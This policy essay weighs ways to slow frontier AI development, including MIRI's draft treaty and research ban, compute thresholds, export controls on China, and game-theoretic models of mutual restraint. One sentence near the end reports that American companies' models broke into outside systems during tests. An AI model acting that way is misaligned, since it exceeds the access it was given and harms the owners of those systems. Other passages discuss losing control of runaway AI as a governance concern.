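Belrose's remaining objection was that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers who didn't join it. How quickly that happens depends on how much followers rely on the leaders. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. On that estimate, Chinese companies would advance at a third to two-thirds of the usual speed. They would slow down because they train on the outputs of American models and use methods discovered in America, and both would stop improving.

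A pause could lengthen the lead at first. Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from all the work that went into the model, and Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. A company that spends the time on security, as Anthropic says it is doing, may end up further ahead than one that keeps racing and has its best model stolen.

Followers slow down much less if they have plenty of chips and good researchers. They will also depend less on the leaders once their own models can do most AI research, so the estimate of a year may soon be too long. Once followers overtake the original leaders, a rule that binds only those leaders gives no protection from the followers' systems.

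A government can avoid this within its own borders by limiting every model above a certain level, whoever trains it. The 2023 letter used this kind of limit, set at GPT-4. But a fixed limit covers more developers every year. If better methods cut the cost of a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost less than $500,000 three years later. Anyone can now download models far stronger than GPT-4, so a limit set at that level in 2023 would restrict many developers who are far from the frontier.

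A limit that rises as the rest of the field advances continues to apply only to the leading companies, but it delays them less. For a delay of about a year, governments can slow those companies and leave everyone else alone, so the claim that frontier progress makes AI less safe doesn't depend on the claim that general progress does. Over a delay of several years, outside research becomes more dangerous the longer the leaders are held back. A method that halves the cost of training changes little while the leaders are far ahead, but during a long pause it could let an unmonitored developer overtake them.

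## Restricting AI research itself

A limit on the leading companies weakens every year because outside research keeps making it cheaper to match them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, wants to restrict the research too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until superintelligence is safe to build, which they think could take decades. They admit that no government is ready to sign it. MIRI was still promoting the draft in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026).

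### What the draft would forbid

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data first, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Illegal |

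Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025. People could keep using them, but nobody could improve them much. Within 120 days, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster couldn't do much with the methods of 2025.

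The draft also restricts research into four things. One is training methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the computing it needs. The others are ways to train models on scattered or unmonitored chips, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach, supervise or publish prohibited research.

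Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. The technical body could let some projects, such as self-driving cars, exceed the training limit. The Swedish hospitals could keep improving their tumour detector, and Cal AI could keep renting existing models. So even this draft targets general methods, wherever people develop them, and doesn't treat every advance in AI capabilities as dangerous.

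Each member country would punish its own offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. A member that broke the rules could face sanctions or lose its chips, and other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

Surprise inspections require consensus on the governing council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 that approved inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which would partly make up for this weakness.

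### Why limit research as well as training

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they recall that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, set off the boom in language models. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would have to police ordinary computers, and would probably fail.

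Scher and colleagues give three ways in which research could defeat a limit on training. Steady progress lowers the computing needed for a given capability, by a factor of three a year on the estimate they use. Sudden jumps can do the same with less warning. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Someone might also get a different kind of AI to work that doesn't need much computing in the first place.

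The steady kind is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C / gᵗ

after t years. With the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. It falls below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ after about 2.6 years, and after 5.1 years it falls below 10²², where nobody has to report anything. At the threefold rate, it takes 4.2 and 8.4 years. To keep the capability out of reach, governments must either keep lowering the limit or slow the research. Lower limits require them to find ever smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect this to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

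The draft's limit already allows more capable models than it did when it was set. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations based on the methods of August 2025. After 16 months of progress at sixfold a year, a run of that size would produce a model that would have needed about 10²⁵ operations in August 2025.

These figures assume that research would continue at the same rate under the limits, but it would probably slow because researchers could no longer run the large experiments that many discoveries depend on. The scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified would also be less useful in training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that better methods matter most behind the frontier, where they let small, cheap models do what previously required far larger ones. Some of that progress may come from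 training small models on the outputs of large ones, and that part would slow if nobody could build better large models.

### How complete a ban would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people", and they leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The next table shows estimates of how different levels of compliance would affect progress. The estimates start from sixfold yearly progress and assume, based on Christiano's guess, that progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.3.

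| Researchers still working | Speed of progress | Years until a 10²⁶ capability needs only 10²⁴ | Years until it needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Half | 81% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 25% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 20 | 41 |

Stopping half the field gains only about seven months, while stopping 99.9% of it gains nearly 18 years. Christiano was guessing about the effect of 10% more researchers, so the bottom rows extrapolate far beyond his guess. People working underground would also have little money, few chips and nobody to check their work, so they would probably do worse than the table suggests. Even so, a weakly enforced ban seems unlikely to gain the decades that MIRI wants.

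The table also counts only human researchers. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing AI couldn't do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so their draft lets people keep using it and focuses on detecting new training. That judgement is out of date, since METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in capabilities. An underground group could now use a downloaded model to work on better algorithms. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold in memory, but many smaller open models would fit. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible.

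### Deciding which research to forbid

Scher and colleagues tried to keep the research ban narrow. The earlier version, in *Article VIII* of the book's supplement, restricted all AI research outside machine learning and any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or more efficient. The later draft restricts only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. This allows more of the harmless research, but it requires someone to predict what a new method will lead to.

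Several cases from earlier sections show how hard that is. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application. RLHF changes how developers train general-purpose models, so the technical body would have to settle the argument between Christiano and his critics about how much it adds to capabilities. The players who got GPT-3 to do arithmetic probably wouldn't have broken a rule, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, but this is uncertain because the commentary on the draft says the ban should also cover algorithms used when running a model. STaR, which trained a model on its own written reasoning, would be much more likely to count as restricted.

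Safety research isn't clearly exempt either. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people could study how existing language models work internally and use what they learn to invent more efficient algorithms. If that danger is serious, it applies to much of the research that tries to make AI understandable.

MIRI would let specialists decide which research to restrict and revise the restrictions as they learn more. The technical body would answer researchers' questions, much as an American agency already decides which nuclear information is secret. The list of approved methods would also simplify inspections, because inspectors who found an unlisted method in a monitored training run wouldn't have to work out how dangerous it is. The list wouldn't help with theory or with experiments too small to monitor.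 In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen the restrictions for up to 30 days without the council's approval, so a legal project could become illegal overnight.

### Watching people instead of chips

Inspectors can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but a researcher with an idea is much harder to find. Scher and colleagues reply that few researchers matter. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments could keep in touch with many of them. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Those people may not work at a top company or attend a conference.

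*Restricting dangerous research*, written for a research fellowship in 2025, compares AI with earlier fields that governments tried to control. Nuclear secrecy was feasible in the early Cold War because governments had three advantages. A single design could save a rival years of experiments, so each secret was worth protecting. Officials could easily recognise dangerous information, such as the exact amount of uranium a bomb needs. And a country that learned the secrets still needed uranium and large plants, which are hard to hide. In AI, researchers carry ideas between companies, the same method can be harmless or harmful, and anyone can rent chips. MIRI's draft would put chips under guard, which would restore some of the third advantage, but it can't do much about the other two.

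The history of cryptography is less encouraging for a ban. The American government classed encryption as a weapon in 1954 and restricted its export. Academics published the main ideas of modern encryption in the 1970s anyway, and activists later printed algorithms on T-shirts. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that the constitution protected the source code of a student, Daniel Bernstein, as speech. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite the same export rules as a precedent, though they say precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it works.

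An American ban on publishing algorithms would probably face the same constitutional objection. The Supreme Court has never settled the question, even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the court could rule. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. They suggest restricting funding and publication first, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as a programme begun in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

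The treaty against biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme for two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. MIRI's draft has much stronger checks, but a government willing to run such a programme could hide a few dozen AI theorists more easily than tens of thousands of weapons staff.

### What the ban would cost

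Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities. Without more efficient chips, hospitals and app makers would also pay more to run the models they are still allowed to have. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for phone chips, so a freeze on manufacturing advances could slow improvements in phones.

Governments could abuse the powers needed to enforce these restrictions, which include tracking researchers and controlling all large clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, dividing control among several countries and making the process transparent. Dividing control would offer little protection at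 first, because the council would start with only two countries.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the restrictions. Someone who expects a private company to build superintelligence within a few years can reasonably prefer inspectors, while someone who doubts it would be accepting definite restrictions on research to prevent a tyranny that may never happen. In either case, a research ban requires much more intrusive powers than a limit on large training runs, and those extra powers need their own justification. The threshold arithmetic justifies them if the limits have to last for many years, but only weakly if they last a year or two.

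### Publishing everything

The AI Futures Project has suggested almost the opposite as part of its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends that AI companies immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep model weights secret. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate what happens in large data centres and limit how fast algorithms improve.

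The plan argues that openness would slow research by removing the reward for it. A company that finds a better algorithm can now keep it secret and pull ahead of its rivals. If it had to share the algorithm immediately, it would have less reason to look for one. For example, companies might stop working on models that reason in a form people can't read, since each would give up a useful safeguard for an advantage its competitors would immediately share. The argument is plausible for companies that sell access to models, but less convincing for academics, who gain their reputations by publishing.

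Openness also helps anyone who is building AI in secret. The plan's rough guess is that covert projects would obtain 67% of algorithmic progress under full openness, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area but could go home, and 14% if nobody could leave or send information out. If the regulated projects' algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and a covert project relied entirely on leaks, the computing it needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in about 3.8, 5.5 or 18 years respectively. The plan's main defence is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being invented, by steering companies towards progress that comes from more computing.

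They still prefer openness because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. If everything were public, outside experts could check a company's safety claims, and governments would depend less on advice from the companies they regulate. MIRI worries more that somebody will publish an algorithm so efficient that no regulation can contain it. Even if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, either could use it without the other noticing, so the agreement might still collapse.

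### Keeping results private without a law

Scientists have sometimes paused their own research voluntarily. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments in genetic engineering, and a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety rules. In 2012 researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. *Restricting dangerous research* counts both pauses as evidence that self-regulation can help, but notes that Soviet scientists continued their genetic experiments during the first. Both pauses covered specific experiments that biologists could recognise, so they are poor models for a pause on ideas about better algorithms.

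MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its new results private is a closer comparison, but nobody has shown that it slowed AI progress. The practice spread beyond MIRI. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* says that people don't discuss detailed designs for AGI because they don't want to help anyone build it, and that this badly hampers debate about how hard alignment is.

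A small minority of researchers can't slow the field much by withholding their work. The same diminishing returns imply that if the 5% of researchers most worried about AI stopped working on capabilities, progress would slow by about 1.5%, a delay of about four weeks over five years. Withholding a paper makes most sense for a rare discovery that nobody else is close to making, or one that would mostly help developers who are behind.

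The leading companies now keep their methods secret on a much larger scale, mainly to stay ahead of competitors. Some campaigners want them to publish even less. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* lists the publication of key techniques among the ways AI companies harm American security.

This secrecy probably concentrates progress more than it slows it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that companies' private methods and the field's shared ones have contributed equally to gains in efficiency, so companies are keeping something valuable from each other. But it also finds that computing power matters more than private methods in determining who leads at the frontier. Capabilities have also advanced faster since companies stopped publishing their best ideas. AI was also taking over more of the research in those years, though, and progress might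 have been even faster if companies had kept publishing.

Secrecy also makes safety work harder. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff describes trying to inform the public about the risk of losing control of the companies' AI. METR had to justify in advance everything it wanted to publish, and couldn't ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. For months, only a few people at METR could see or discuss all the answers. Companies could fix much of this without giving their methods to competitors if they let evaluators see everything their own researchers see and publish any safety findings.

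## Pressing other countries to slow down

If a country restricts its own companies and researchers, people elsewhere can carry on developing AI. Americans who oppose slowing AI usually worry about China. In September President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Many of his opponents share the worry. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything else.

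The objection assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present speed if American ones slowed down, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the consequences of a faster race.

### How much Chinese progress depends on America

Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing. They therefore think American rules could come first and later expand into an international agreement, the reverse of the order in their *AI 2040* plan.

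A little algebra shows how much delay this would allow. Suppose America leads by L months of normal progress. A share a of Chinese progress is independent, and the rest speeds up or slows down with American progress. If American companies run at a fraction s of their normal speed, Chinese companies run at a + (1 − a)·s. The gap then closes at a rate of a·(1 − s), so China draws level after

L / (a·(1 − s)) months

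Each of those months delays American progress by (1 − s) months, so the total delay before America loses its lead is L/a, regardless of the speed s. America can get the same total delay from a complete halt or from a longer partial slowdown.

| American lead | A third of Chinese progress is independent | Two-thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months of delay | 6 | 4 |
| 8 months | 24 | 12 | 8 |
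| 18 months | 54 | 27 | 18 |

The first two rows use the low and high ends of Lifland and colleagues' range for the current lead. Even if Chinese progress were fully independent, America could delay by several months without falling behind. How much longer it could delay depends on *a*, which nobody has measured.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's share would be under 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion tokens it had used to train an earlier model. But developers use such data late in training, when small amounts can change a model a great deal. The number of exchanges shows that copying happened, but we can infer little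 from it about how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copied data.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers can make progress without learning from American models. DeepSeek trained a model to reason without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks, although access to Mythos 5 was restricted and Moonshot presumably had little chance to train on its answers. Moonshot could still have learned from Anthropic's public models, which share much of Mythos 5's training.

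A better test would track Chinese models' progress after American companies cut off a source of data, for instance by hiding their models' reasoning or closing fraudulent accounts. If progress slowed within a few months, that would support the reply. If the lag stayed the same, either the copying mattered little or the Chinese companies had found another way to get the data. A ban that is only partly effective doesn't show which explanation is right. On present evidence, the reply seems right about a slowdown of several months. It is much less secure about one of several years, because by then Chinese models may do most of the research themselves.

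### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has progressively tightened limits on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to both the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States.

The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies can't import but can rent over the internet from, say, a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be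 diverted. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the rate assumed earlier for a well-used chip, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A small Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to build a product or test a new method, but nobody can rent enough in one place to train a frontier model quickly. The rule treats data centres that work as a unit as one site, but separate sites might each stay under the limit. Such sites would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for running finished ones.

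Despite chip controls, China has so far stayed closer behind America in AI than supporters of the controls hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing technology to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five, while putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than America. The best Chinese models now trail the best American models on sale by months, so either many chips are getting past the controls or chips matter less than the essay suggests.

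Critics have long objected that export controls push other countries to do without American technology. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* sets out the case for selling that technology everywhere instead, so that the world comes to depend on it. Some of what critics predicted is happening. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the most advanced chips require a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make, which is a reason to believe him. If superintelligence is a few years away,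 controls may work for long enough. Over 20 years they probably won't, and the American government would then have lost its easiest means of pressure.

### Conditions on trade and access

Export controls hinder China without giving it any reason to slow down. The new rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, however careful they are. Conditions that the other side can meet could give it a reason. For example, America could license more chips to companies that let inspectors watch their training runs, or lower tariffs in return for testing rules.

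In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China. Chhabra told the senators that no other frontier company had gone so far. The restriction is closer to a ban than a condition, because a Chinese company can't regain access by adopting Anthropic's safety standards.

The US and China could conceivably exchange AI safety rules for tariff cuts, since they already discuss AI alongside tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. But negotiators could also give up a safety rule to win a trade concession, and each side has an incentive to demand concessions for precautions it would have taken anyway.

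### Safety or advantage

A government that speeds up its own AI while hindering a rival's is seeking an advantage. This may also make the world safer, but only some safety arguments support that conclusion. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an American one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and a faster American programme makes things worse. If the main danger is carelessness caused by competition, hindering China helps only when American companies use the extra time to be careful. The case for speed holds only if it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first.

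Suppose the chance of disaster, counting a lasting tyranny as a disaster, is 10% if America builds superintelligence first and 20% if China does. If America has an 80% chance of being first, the total risk is 12%. Chip controls that raise America's chance of being first to 90% would lower the total to 11%. A crash programme could also raise it to 90%, but if the hurry increases the risk from an American system from 10% to 11%, the total is 11.9%, barely below the original 12%. On these invented figures, the controls are clearly better than the crash programme, and they'd be better still if America then slowed down.

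This is roughly Amodei's position. He wants slower progress at home, coordination with China on safety and continued export controls. He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks that controlling the pace of AI worldwide will need China's cooperation. Export controls would let America slow down for longer. Anthropic thinks that stopping chip smuggling and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help in safety talks with Chinese experts. In the earlier table, an 18-month lead allows more than twice as much delay as an eight-month one.

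The argument is coherent, but it depends on America using its lead to slow down. So far Washington has adopted the part of the plan that burdens American AI developers least. In September Amodei asked it to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. By November a rule on remote access was in force, but no law limited how fast any American company could develop AI. A longer lead may also make agreement harder, because the leading country would need a deal less and the other would have little reason to sign one that kept it behind.

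Officials in Beijing objected as soon as the September essay came out. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry, who warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would slow down if America did. Xinhua's report of his remarks doesn't include the phrase "Cold War". TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier* attributes "Cold War playbook" to Beijing in general and uses "Cold War tactic" in its headline, while Stan attributes the criticism to the commerce ministry.

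It's easy to see why the Cold War comparison caught on. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the whole world in grave danger, and he wanted China to cooperate on pacing while America withheld chips. In a June essay, he had also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access. Outside China, The Decoder also compared that essay to a Cold War playbook. Castillo and Chan report that the state-run Global Times dismissed the September essay in an editorial, but also that the head of China's security ministry had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing objected to the terms offered, which doesn't show that it thinks AI is safe.

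A centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind Amodei's June essay, and the gap between companies' safety claims and their concrete interests. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors can't get chips. But it would also lose sales under the slowdown Amodei proposes at home, so self-interest explains his support for export controls much better than it explains the rest of his proposals. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but still thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. That seems tactically right, since the same controls would be harder to dismiss as containment if they came with a published list of conditions for lifting them.

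### When both sides would hold back

John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that neither side can usefully hold back unless it expects its rival to do the same. Game theory can model this with two equally strong countries that each choose to restrain AI development or to race. If there is no catastrophe, they split 100 points equally when they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

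The chance of catastrophe is 5% when both countries show restraint. People who think racing is fairly safe put the chance at 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, while people who think it's dangerous put it at 50% and 60%. Each entry in the table is a country's points multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe, with country A's result first.

| Choices | Both think racing is fairly safe | Both think racing is dangerous |
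|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 47.5, 47.5 | 47.5, 47.5 |
| A races, B restrains | 72, 18 | 40, 10 |
| A restrains, B races | 18, 72 | 10, 40 |
| Both race | 40, 40 | 20, 20 |

If racing seems fairly safe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 40 each, although they would have got 47.5 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worth little.

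If racing seems dangerous, a country that trusts the other to hold back prefers to hold back too, since 47.5 is more than 40, but a country that expects the other to race will also race, since 20 is more than 10. Mutual restraint is stable once it exists, but it can collapse if either country fears the other will race. Each country needs to be at least 57% confident that the other is holding back for restraint to be its better choice. With these payoffs, a country no longer gains by racing alone once the chance of catastrophe from one country racing is above about 41%.

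Verification helps in both cases. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability d before it has gained anything, and both countries then race. When racing seems fairly safe, a country that cheats can expect 72·(1 − d) + 40·d, which is less than the 47.5 it would get by complying if d is above about 77%. Good inspection can therefore sustain an agreement between governments that aren't very worried about AI. When both think racing is dangerous, inspection helps by raising each side's confidence that the other will comply above 57%.

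Inspectors would probably need powers much like those in MIRI's draft treaty. Finding a large data centre is easier than checking what it is used for, because the same building can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

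Governments' beliefs matter as much as inspections. If America thinks racing is fairly safe and China thinks it's dangerous, then without an agreement America will race and China will have to race too. Evidence of danger would do more to restrain them if it convinced both governments than if it convinced only one. The temptation to break an agreement also depends on how much each government thinks the winner would get. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If they think racing is fairly safe but the winner would get only 52 of the 100 points, racing alone would bring them 46.8, and they would have no reason to break an agreement. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" puts the prize near 100, where the temptation is greatest.

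### Threats

A government could also threaten to stop a foreign project by force. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to attack and no government could safely ignore a rival close to superintelligence. It recommends making this standoff more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

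The threat works only if sabotage would leave a country worse off than if it had not raced. In the table, a country that races alone when racing is fairly safe expects 72 points. If sabotage only returned it to 47.5, it would lose nothing by racing. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 20 points, a 55% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the country.

The main objection is that rivals may not notice a decisive advance in AI. Unlike a nuclear attack, which everybody would notice, it could come from a better algorithm inside a data centre that looks the same as before. If a government waits for proof, it may be too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary training run. Sabotage might also delay the other side by only a few weeks if it has copies of its model and spare chips. A country that expects attacks also has good reason to hide its computing,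 which would make later inspections harder.

In Time magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more drastic measure, an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should track every advanced chip and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. Unlike the chip controls, his ban would bind the countries that enforce it, so the charge of seeking an advantage doesn't apply.

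An attack on a nuclear power might cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. If a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a third of humanity, it must lower the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1.7 percentage points to reduce expected deaths among people now alive. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him a strike on the only project breaking the ban would easily meet that threshold. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10%, spread over many projects and years, could justify a strike on hardly any single data centre. The threat of a strike is also least believable against China, which could strike back.

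### What governments agreed in 2026

The agreements governments have reached are much milder. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government announced after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Both said they would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

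A hotline like this can stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other. That matters after a year in which American companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. But by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

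*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Sharing testing practices could still help the two governments agree on a limit later, because they can't agree to stop at a level of capability that they measure differently.

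The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the rule's purpose and doesn't mention the risk of losing control of AI.

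Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. He also said that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement, so it isn't clear how firm the commitment is. Such a rule would make an accidental war less likely, but both countries could follow it and still race to build superintelligence.

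Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His language is close to Xi's, so China may find the principle easy to accept. Both powers would find independent checks harder to accept. The compact as outlined wouldn't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

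In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the Chinese and American governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, since a channel for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi will have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though they also have unresolved tariff issues to discuss there.
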